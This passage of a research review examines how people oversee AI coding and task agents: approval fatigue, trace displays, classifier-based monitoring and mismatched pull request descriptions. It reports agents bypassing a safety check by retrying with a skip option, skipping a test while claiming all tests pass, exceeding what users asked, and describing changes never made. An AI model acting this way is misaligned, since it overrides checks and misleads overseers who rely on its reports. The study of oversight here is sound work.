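The specification display did best but took longest. Each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The first column represents only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23.

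Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that its steps "seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible plan but not how well the agent carried out each step. By contrast, participants praised the list of assumptions for showing choices that the agent had made without asking, and one valued the specification display for showing what the agent had failed to find.

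### A faster review with more confidence in the misses

The final interface combined the checklist with the original trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unknown. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong. Participants could check anything in a browser and had a loose limit of five minutes per run.

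The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Participants who caught an error took 271 seconds on average with the original display and 230 with the new one. The difference of 41 seconds, divided by a spread of about 62, is 0.67, and the correction lowers it to 0.65. The minus sign in the table means the new display took less time.

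| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements on all runs | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because there were so few participants. The intervals for time and accuracy include zero, so chance could explain both differences. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

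Participants were slightly more accurate with the new display only because they wrongly rejected no correct results with it, compared with two with the original display. They made 48 judgements with each display, 24 of them on wrong results, and the published averages imply that they caught 13 of those 24 with either display.

Based on the published averages, confidence was also a less useful warning of errors with the new display. With the original display, participants who accepted a result rated their confidence at 5.0 on average when the result was correct and 3.6 when it was wrong. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. A manager who sent low-confidence approvals for a second review would have caught some of the errors with the original display and probably few with the new one.

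The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks added to the false confidence. They filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In the billing example, a checklist made this way would show a green tick beside "all tests pass".

### Dangerous requests in a coding session

Approval requests take much less time to read than traces, but a reviewer may see dozens in a day. Real users approve nearly all of them, but because most requests are harmless, the approval rate reveals little about how often users miss errors. Experimenters can measure this by planting dangerous requests and counting how many are approved.

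Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

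The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated classifier that reviews each action before it runs stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline directly measures approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, since the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan's model assumed a reviewer who catches everything at first and never catches less than 20 percent, whereas these testers started at about 17 percent.

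Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have helped little. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, so together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The 13.6 percent figure may not apply to engineers at work. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, but they may have concentrated on the coding. Some of the decline from 17 to 5 percent over a session could also reflect who reached the later prompts. Anthropic does not report randomizing the position of the planted command, and people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

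Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and it sells an agent that is more useful when it runs without interruption. It built the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so a test with clearly dangerous commands suits it. The company does not report how often the classifier or the testers stopped harmless commands in this experiment. These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they seem unlikely to explain all of a 75-point difference on identical commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

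### Why other experiments find better reviewers

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions and spent 142 seconds on all 18 requests, or about eight seconds each.

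Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of requests. In one, a model let through eight actions that looked harmless and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group stopped 53.9 percent of those seven, so reviewing fewer actions, with a larger share of risky ones, did not make them more effective. They may not have been tired enough in such a short session to benefit from fewer requests.

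In the other, participants first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then received 10.9 requests on average but stopped only about 40 percent of the excessive actions. When the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent among people who had to approve everything. These approval rates are not fully comparable, because the rules determined which requests each person saw. Writing the rules also took time, and the total saving of about 13 seconds could be due to chance.

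The contents of a request can matter more than the number of requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, the file name and the recipient all look acceptable, and a reviewer can see the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

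Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Brier score |
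|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 0.210 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 0.187 |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 0.164 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 0.143 |

With more information, reviewers in this experiment missed fewer violations and had less misplaced confidence, but they took more than twice as long to decide with the full log as with a short description. The log may not account for all of the improvement, because the display that added it also added the user's original instructions. Reminding reviewers of those instructions might have achieved part of the improvement in much less time.

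Reorganising the same facts seemed to help further without adding time. After statistical adjustment, the share of violations approved was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reorganising did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where participants approved seven of 30 requests with each display.

The share of bad requests differed across the three experiments, and this probably affects the results strongly. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were bad, as were seven of 18 in Yan's, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command among many ordinary prompts. Someone who has just refused two requests is more likely to expect another bad one than an engineer whose agent has behaved well all morning. None of the experiments varied this share while keeping everything else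 the same, but Hossain and colleagues recommend doing so as a next step. Dangerous requests are presumably rare in ordinary use, so Anthropic's design is the most realistic of the three in this respect.

Well-timed requests for confirmation can also save work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. One version of the agent asked for confirmation only at the end of a task, and another also asked at intermediate points chosen by a mathematical model. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5 percent, because an error found early leaves less work to redo, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The study does not show whether people would keep checking carefully if such requests arrived all day.

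### Longer explanations and trust

A longer explanation can make people trust an answer more without helping them judge whether it is correct. The main evidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Across its experiments, 301 participants read a language model's explanation of its answer to a trivia or exam question and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

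For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants were most confident after the long explanations and least confident after the briefest version.

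The researchers measured how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculating how often the correct one had received the higher estimate. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and a statistical test favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about four to one. The hundred extra words raised participants' confidence without detectably improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

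Wording also affected participants' confidence, and they gave much lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure". In a simulation based on the same data, the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and participants' estimates were then closer to the truth. Readers can therefore make good use of expressed doubt, although the reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests penalised it.

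Reasoning traces are usually much longer than 115 words. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed such traces to people who could not easily check a model's answers themselves. The 125 participants were high school graduates, who judged the model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

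| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for traces. Showing people the full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones.

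The group that saw arguments for and against did best on wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point drop relative to the group that saw no explanation could be due to chance.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87 percent of those answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36 percent of answers and judged 67 percent correctly, which suggests that an unconvincing trace made them more cautious.

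*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also reports that participants did not perform best with the format they liked most. Fifty people looked for planted errors in solutions by GPT-5, presented in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they located the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time and saw an error in 7.7 percent of the sound solutions. With the most popular format, which stated a plan before carrying it out, they located the faulty step 57.1 percent of the time and saw an error in 19.2 percent of the sound solutions.

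Reviewers made at most 50 judgements per format, divided between sound and faulty solutions, so the difference in false alarms probably comes from about three judgements. The difference in locating errors is larger and harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that an overseer should not choose a justification template by asking reviewers which one they like.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 participants found much longer, reader-oriented explanations of mathematics problems more useful and easier to use than standard ones, but they did not judge the answers more accurately. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked each claim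 in an answer about research papers to its evidence lowered people's trust in the model, but their reliance on it and reported confidence stayed about the same.

### When reviewers catch a silent error

Only three of these experiments measured time, missed errors and confidence together: the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which observed programmers as they checked a coding agent's work. That task is close to the billing example.

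| Experiment | Time | Missed errors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Time to judge a run | Wrong results accepted | Rated after each run |
| Hossain and colleagues | Time per decision | Violations approved | Compared with outcomes |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Time per task | Hidden defects left in the code | Rated after each task |
| Yan | Total time on requests and rules | Excessive actions allowed | Not a main measure |
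| Anthropic | Not reported | Dangerous commands approved | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | Time to complete a task | Not a main measure | Not a main measure |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Not reported | Only through confidence | Estimated probability of a correct answer |
| Palod and colleagues | Not reported | Wrong answers accepted | Rated after each problem |
| Lim and colleagues | Logged, but not among the main results | Planted errors not located | Ratings of reliance |

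Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that broke a requirement but passed the automated checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they found and fixed the defect.

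Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer tasks also included repairing the code, so extra reading time may not explain the whole difference. Typing was a poor sign of care. Participants spent 62 percent of the time not typing when they dealt with the defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time.

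Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than their ratings of confidence. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. Ten of them rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they caught the defect, and only one rated it as less thorough. The ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks but not for comparing different people. A company could therefore treat a reviewer's report of checking less carefully than usual as a sign that he may have missed a defect, even if he is sure that the code is fine.

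Advanced programmers also resolved more of the silent defects than beginners did, 57 percent compared with about 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. In some tasks the automated checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. When a silent defect came in the next task, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The groups were small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the task.

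## Usage data and interviews from deployed agents

Data from ordinary use show what people do when the project is their own and the agent is usually right, but unlike in the experiments with planted errors, researchers don't know in advance where the mistakes are. The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic and covers Claude Code, its coding agent. Other evidence comes from interviews with developers and public records of code that agents have submitted to shared projects.

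### Permission requests and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

Most permission requests are harmless, so the figure for plans is better evidence of how carefully people read. Users sent back two plans in five, which they would not have done if they were clicking through without reading. Some of them may have changed their minds or wanted a small addition, though. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved.

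Plans differ from permission requests in several ways that could explain the contrast. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. A permission request concerns one command, arrives in the middle of the work, and may be one of hundreds that day. Changing a plan also takes little work, because the agent has not yet built anything on it. Plans probably need changes more often than single commands do, so part of the contrast may have nothing to do with attention. Still, the figures suggest that people read a record more closely when it comes before a decision they understand and can still influence.

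Reading the plan would not have helped much in the billing example. The engineer would have seen a sensible proposal to reproduce the error, correct the function and run the tests. The agent did not decide to skip a test until step 31, after a failure that nobody could have predicted when the plan was written.

Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they receive. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5 percent, and rules that let a language such as Python run anything, which is nearly equivalent, at another 43 percent. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. The 97 percent figure therefore covers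 only the requests that users had not turned off.

### Harm with and without manual approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier from Anthropic's experiment checks actions in place of the user. To compare auto mode with user review, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

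Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

Users chose the mode themselves, which limits the comparison. Engineers who work on production systems may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, and a mistake there does more damage than the same mistake in a prototype. The broad rules described above also complicate the comparison, because they stay active under manual approval but not in auto mode. Some of the harmful commands in the "manual" sessions may therefore have run without anyone seeing a request, and Anthropic does not report how many did.

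The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions, and 63 of those 1,000 contain serious harm. If it flags auto mode sessions at the same rate, 24 of the flagged sessions contain serious harm. If it flags them three times as often, the number is 72, and auto mode looks worse. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates.

Grading by a model adds further uncertainty. The grader may miss the same kinds of harm that the classifier misses, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The results agree with those from Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers, where selection was not a problem, but add only modest support.

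The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. When the company added the explanations and tool outputs back, the classifier did worse on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The sample was small, and the test did not separate the effect of explanations from that of tool outputs. Even so, a check that ignores the agent's explanations cannot be misled by them, which is an obvious advantage over a reviewer who relies on them.

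The full system missed 17 percent of those 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

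Anthropic's internal incident log also records mistakes agents made in ordinary work. One user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another case, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing new software, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check, much like the agent at step 31. Anthropic attributes such incidents to excessive initiative. The published examples don't address whether the agents reported their actions truthfully.

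### How developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise software agents. Most were experienced programmers, 12 used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete. They then worked out a plan with it, dividing large tasks into small ones and sometimes writing the hardest piece of code themselves. They did this to reduce checking and repair later.

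Few of the developers watched the agent work. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who did usually only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the tasks were small and finished quickly. The developers noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One no longer tried to correct an agent midway and would instead stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

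The developers lacked information about several parts of the system. One used an agent that another team had installed and did not know how that team had chosen the model. Others did not know what happened to customer data they sent to an outside provider. The agent's explanations did not settle these doubts. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 percent of the time, while still sounding confident.

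The developers also found the finished code hard to read because they had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change the font size. After asking the agent to fix a mistake, a developer had to reread everything in case the agent had also changed something else.

To cope, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
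- They skimmed summaries, explanations and code for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

The first three would probably miss the skipped test in the billing example, since the plan was sound, the remaining tests passed and the summary looked normal. The fourth is hardest to avoid. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, which helps only if the two do not make the same mistakes.

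Developers reviewed agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews cannot show how common these habits are, and the participants worked mostly on short tasks at well-funded companies. By August 2026, one of Anthropic's customers was running research agents overnight and reviewing the finished changes in the morning. Someone who works that way cannot watch the agents run, so they depend even more on the records the agents leave.

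### A correct result from the wrong method

Fieldwork by Passi and Singh in the computational biology laboratory shows how checking only the result can fail. One task asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

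Reading through agents' steps can take far longer than the task seems to deserve. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. In a walking fly the two lines rise and fall in turn, so a different pattern means that something has gone wrong. However, the plot still looks right when every label is off by one video frame. This happens if an agent forgets that two programming languages the laboratory uses number their data from different starting points.

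Passi and Singh argue that agents should give people "actionable, not exhaustive" information. The plot is a good example, but it worked because an expert already knew what a walking fly looks like. In unfamiliar work, there may be no one who knows which short check to ask for.

### Whether pull request descriptions match the code

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base, with a description for the person who decides whether to merge it. An agent that writes this description is justifying the change. Because many projects are public, researchers can compare thousands of these justifications with the code.

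Two sources give data on the length of pull request descriptions, but neither shows whether an agent writes more than a person would about the same change. In *PR4Code* (2026), a general collection, the median description is 577 characters long in Java projects and 669 in Python projects, or roughly 100 words. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents but reports only relative lengths. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot wrote especially long descriptions, while OpenAI Codex used headings and lists the most.

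The next table combines outcomes from that study with results from Gong, Pinna and colleagues' *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026). They checked 23,247 pull requests from the same collection for clear mismatches between description and code.

| Agent | Share merged | Median time until merged or closed | Clear mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | About 1 minute | 0.8% |
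| Cursor | 65.2% | 54 minutes | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 2 hours | 0.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours | 0.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours | 8.7% |

These times are a poor measure of how much developers read. Half of the Codex requests closed within about a minute, which leaves no time for a real review. Developers may have read the change before opening the request, or not at all. Human reviewers commented on only 22 percent of all requests. Requests with more structured descriptions tended to move faster, but these came mainly from Codex, which also made smaller changes.

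Gong and colleagues found a clear mismatch in 406 requests, or 1.7 percent of the total. They also classified by hand 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly mismatched. The most common fault, at 45 percent, was claiming changes the agent had not made. Another 22 percent left out significant changes, and 19 percent contained only generic or unfinished text.

Some of the false claims may be less serious than they sound. Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 mismatches, and without it the mismatch rate falls to 0.8 percent. Projects merged only 3 percent of Copilot's mismatched requests. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these requests were abandoned drafts.

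The method scores each description on whether its length suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions are the ones that changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. In a check against 600 requests that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 55 percent of the clear mismatches, and 74 percent of the requests it marked were real mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of mismatches would be about 2.4 percent.

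A description of the billing fix would probably pass. It mentions tests, a test file changed, and the wording fits a bug fix. The method cannot detect that "all tests pass" is misleading. Its first criterion also penalizes a short description of a large change even if it is accurate, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. A company that used such a score to grade its agents would encourage longer descriptions.

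Projects merged 28 percent of mismatched requests, compared with 80 percent of the others, and those they merged took an average of 56 hours instead of 16. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Reviewers may have noticed the false descriptions, or an agent that failed at the task may have produced both bad code and a bad description.

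Comparisons with people do not show that agents describe their work less accurately overall. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how similar descriptions were in meaning to the code, and agents scored slightly higher than people on one measure (0.936 versus 0.929). *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better at describing individual steps, while people were better at summarising a whole pull request, which matters more to a reviewer with little time. Both studies measure resemblance, so a description could score well even if it left out the most important line of code.

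### The work left for reviewers

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. Of these, 78 percent reported an increase in the number of pull requests needing review since pull requests by agents became common in their projects, and 58 percent called the increase moderate or significant. Respondents were relying on memory and had chosen to answer a survey about agents, so their answers may overstate the change.

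A good description of a code change used to be some evidence that the author had thought about the change, because writing one took effort, but an agent can write one in seconds. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers wanted other evidence before they spent time on a change, such as a limited scope, tests beyond the automatic ones, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. A polished description could still leave them unsure about all of these. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of human review than code written by people.

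The work of reviewing agent-assisted pull requests is more of a concern than their outcomes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 with the same number made without it by the same developers. Projects accepted 84 percent of the first group and 91 percent of the second, and they merged a similar share of each without revision. However, 40 percent of the Claude Code requests had several purposes, compared with 12 percent of the others, which may make them harder to review.

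*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. Agents tended to work on repetitive and well-defined tasks, so the result does not show that light review is safe for harder tasks.

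### When projects ask agents for logging

Agents also help determine what future logs will contain when they write logging statements, which are lines of code that make a program record events such as a failed payment. These records are separate from the log of the agent's own run, but researchers can use them to test whether agents produce more documentation when asked.

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people. In 45 of 77 projects, agents changed logging statements in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. Where both changed them, agents made about 30 percent more logging changes per thousand lines of code, largely because their pull requests were smaller. The difference almost disappeared in large pull requests. Agents' log messages were also about the same length as people's,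 so agents showed no general tendency to pad.

Explicit requests for logging made little difference. Only 61 of the 1,308 pull requests with available instructions included one. The researchers report that agents failed to comply 67 percent of the time, but this figure appears to come from 15 requests in task descriptions, of which agents met five. Standing instruction files asked for more logging in another 36 cases, and agents complied in three, though they may not always have received the files. Agents changed logging in 15 percent of the pull requests with a logging instruction and 21 percent of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

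People made 72.5 percent of the later changes to agents' logging, usually without commenting on the problem. Ouatiti and colleagues call these people "silent janitors". But logging written by people needed later changes slightly more often (in 82 percent of pull requests, compared with 77 percent for agents), so the figures don't show that agents created more repair work.

Here, a demand for records led to too little documentation. This does not contradict the experiments in which a prompt produced longer text, because an instruction in a project file is easier to overlook and missing logging rarely makes an automated test fail. An agent has little reason to document defensively if nobody judges its documentation.

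### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. As agents take over a task, people practise it less and lose track of the details. They are then least prepared for the rare failures where a person is most needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983.

Training could make careless approval more common. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it is fluent, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, the next model learns to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers are then more likely to approve plans carelessly. Reward models can spread a preference for length in the same way, though here the user is the judge. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a potential one and do not claim that anyone has observed it in full.

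The evidence cited for skill decline comes mainly from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts of boredom. The rise in approvals from 93 to 97 percent could reflect declining skills, but it could also reflect better agents or a different group of users. Users who reject 39 percent of plans are still paying some attention, and they may be saving it for decisions where it makes a difference. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to distinguish this from a loss of ability.

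One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because tired people are less able to use them.

Passi and Singh put more of the blame on design. They observe that companies often find it easier to add a confirmation request than to give a usable account of what the agent has done. A pause button doesn't help much if users can't tell when to press it. More reliable agents may be harder to oversee, because people become complacent when failures are rare.

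None of these authors wants to remove people from oversight. Passi and Singh favour deliberate interruptions at points where a person can still change the outcome, and they want employers to give reviewers the time and authority to act. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of these policies, 74 percent required human involvement.

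The strongest reason to keep some approvals is that only the user knows what she meant. Most of the classifier's misses were mistakes about consent, and a short question to the user could have settled many of them. This supports asking when permission is unclear or when the agent departs from the agreed plan, such as by skipping a test, but not asking about every command.

To measure whether reviewers are wearing down, deployers could plant known errors in an agent's output and record how many each reviewer catches over time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this, along with tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that both are forms of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of improving oversight. Reviewers who expect to be judged on such figures might start documenting their diligence defensively.

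## Evidence from medicine, banking, workplace safety and auditing

Doctors and banks have spent decades writing records for outsiders who judge their work, so researchers can study what happens as documentation requirements grow and, in a few cases, after they ease. The writers of these records differ from AI agents in important ways, but the readers have the same limits as anyone who reviews an agent's work.

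### Clinical notes that grew by repetition

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, analysed 2.7 million outpatient notes from a university hospital in Oregon. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. When the same clinician had also written the patient's previous note, the median share of the new note that repeated it word for word rose from 48 to 59 percent.

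These figures suggest that a typical note grew from about 190 repeated words and 210 new ones in 2009 to about 380 repeated words and 260 new ones in 2018. Repetition would then account for about three quarters of the growth. The estimate is rough because the researchers could measure repetition in fewer than half of the notes.

In 2018, clinicians typed 29 percent of the text in an average note, copied 15 percent, and used templates for the other 56 percent. Rule and colleagues warn that a template can insert default findings from an examination the clinician never performed. An agent makes the same kind of error when it fills in "alternatives considered" without having considered any.

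Clinicians who joined the hospital later also wrote longer notes. Rule and colleagues estimated that someone who started in 2018 would write notes 26 percent longer than a similar colleague who started in 2005. Newcomers may have modeled their notes on existing ones, but the researchers could not identify the cause.

Downing, Bates and Longhurst found that doctors' notes in the United States are, on average, four times as long as those in other countries, according to Stanford Medicine's *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (2018). All the data came from users of the Epic records system, so the choice of software is unlikely to explain the gap. The three doctors suspect American regulation, but their comparison cannot separate regulation from differences in payment, lawsuits or training.

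Doctors give several reasons for long notes. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an article about neurology notes, says that from 1995 American doctors earned more for a visit if they documented more elements of it. The article's other reasons are easy copying and the maxim "If it wasn't documented, it wasn't done", which encourages doctors to list everything they looked for and did not find. *Comparing International Experiences With Electronic Health Records Among Emergency Medicine Physicians* cites a 2018 poll in which only 8 percent of American doctors thought the main purpose of documentation was clinical. In the paper's own interviews, many American doctors named record systems as a cause of burnout, but no Norwegian doctor did.

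Notes can also get longer when new people can read them. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change* found that cancer specialists' progress notes grew by about 500 characters after patients gained access to them, while first-visit notes and letters stayed the same length. The general practitioners in England, by contrast, expected to write less when patients could read their notes. A new audience alone therefore doesn't predict whether a record will grow or shrink.

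### After the billing rule changed

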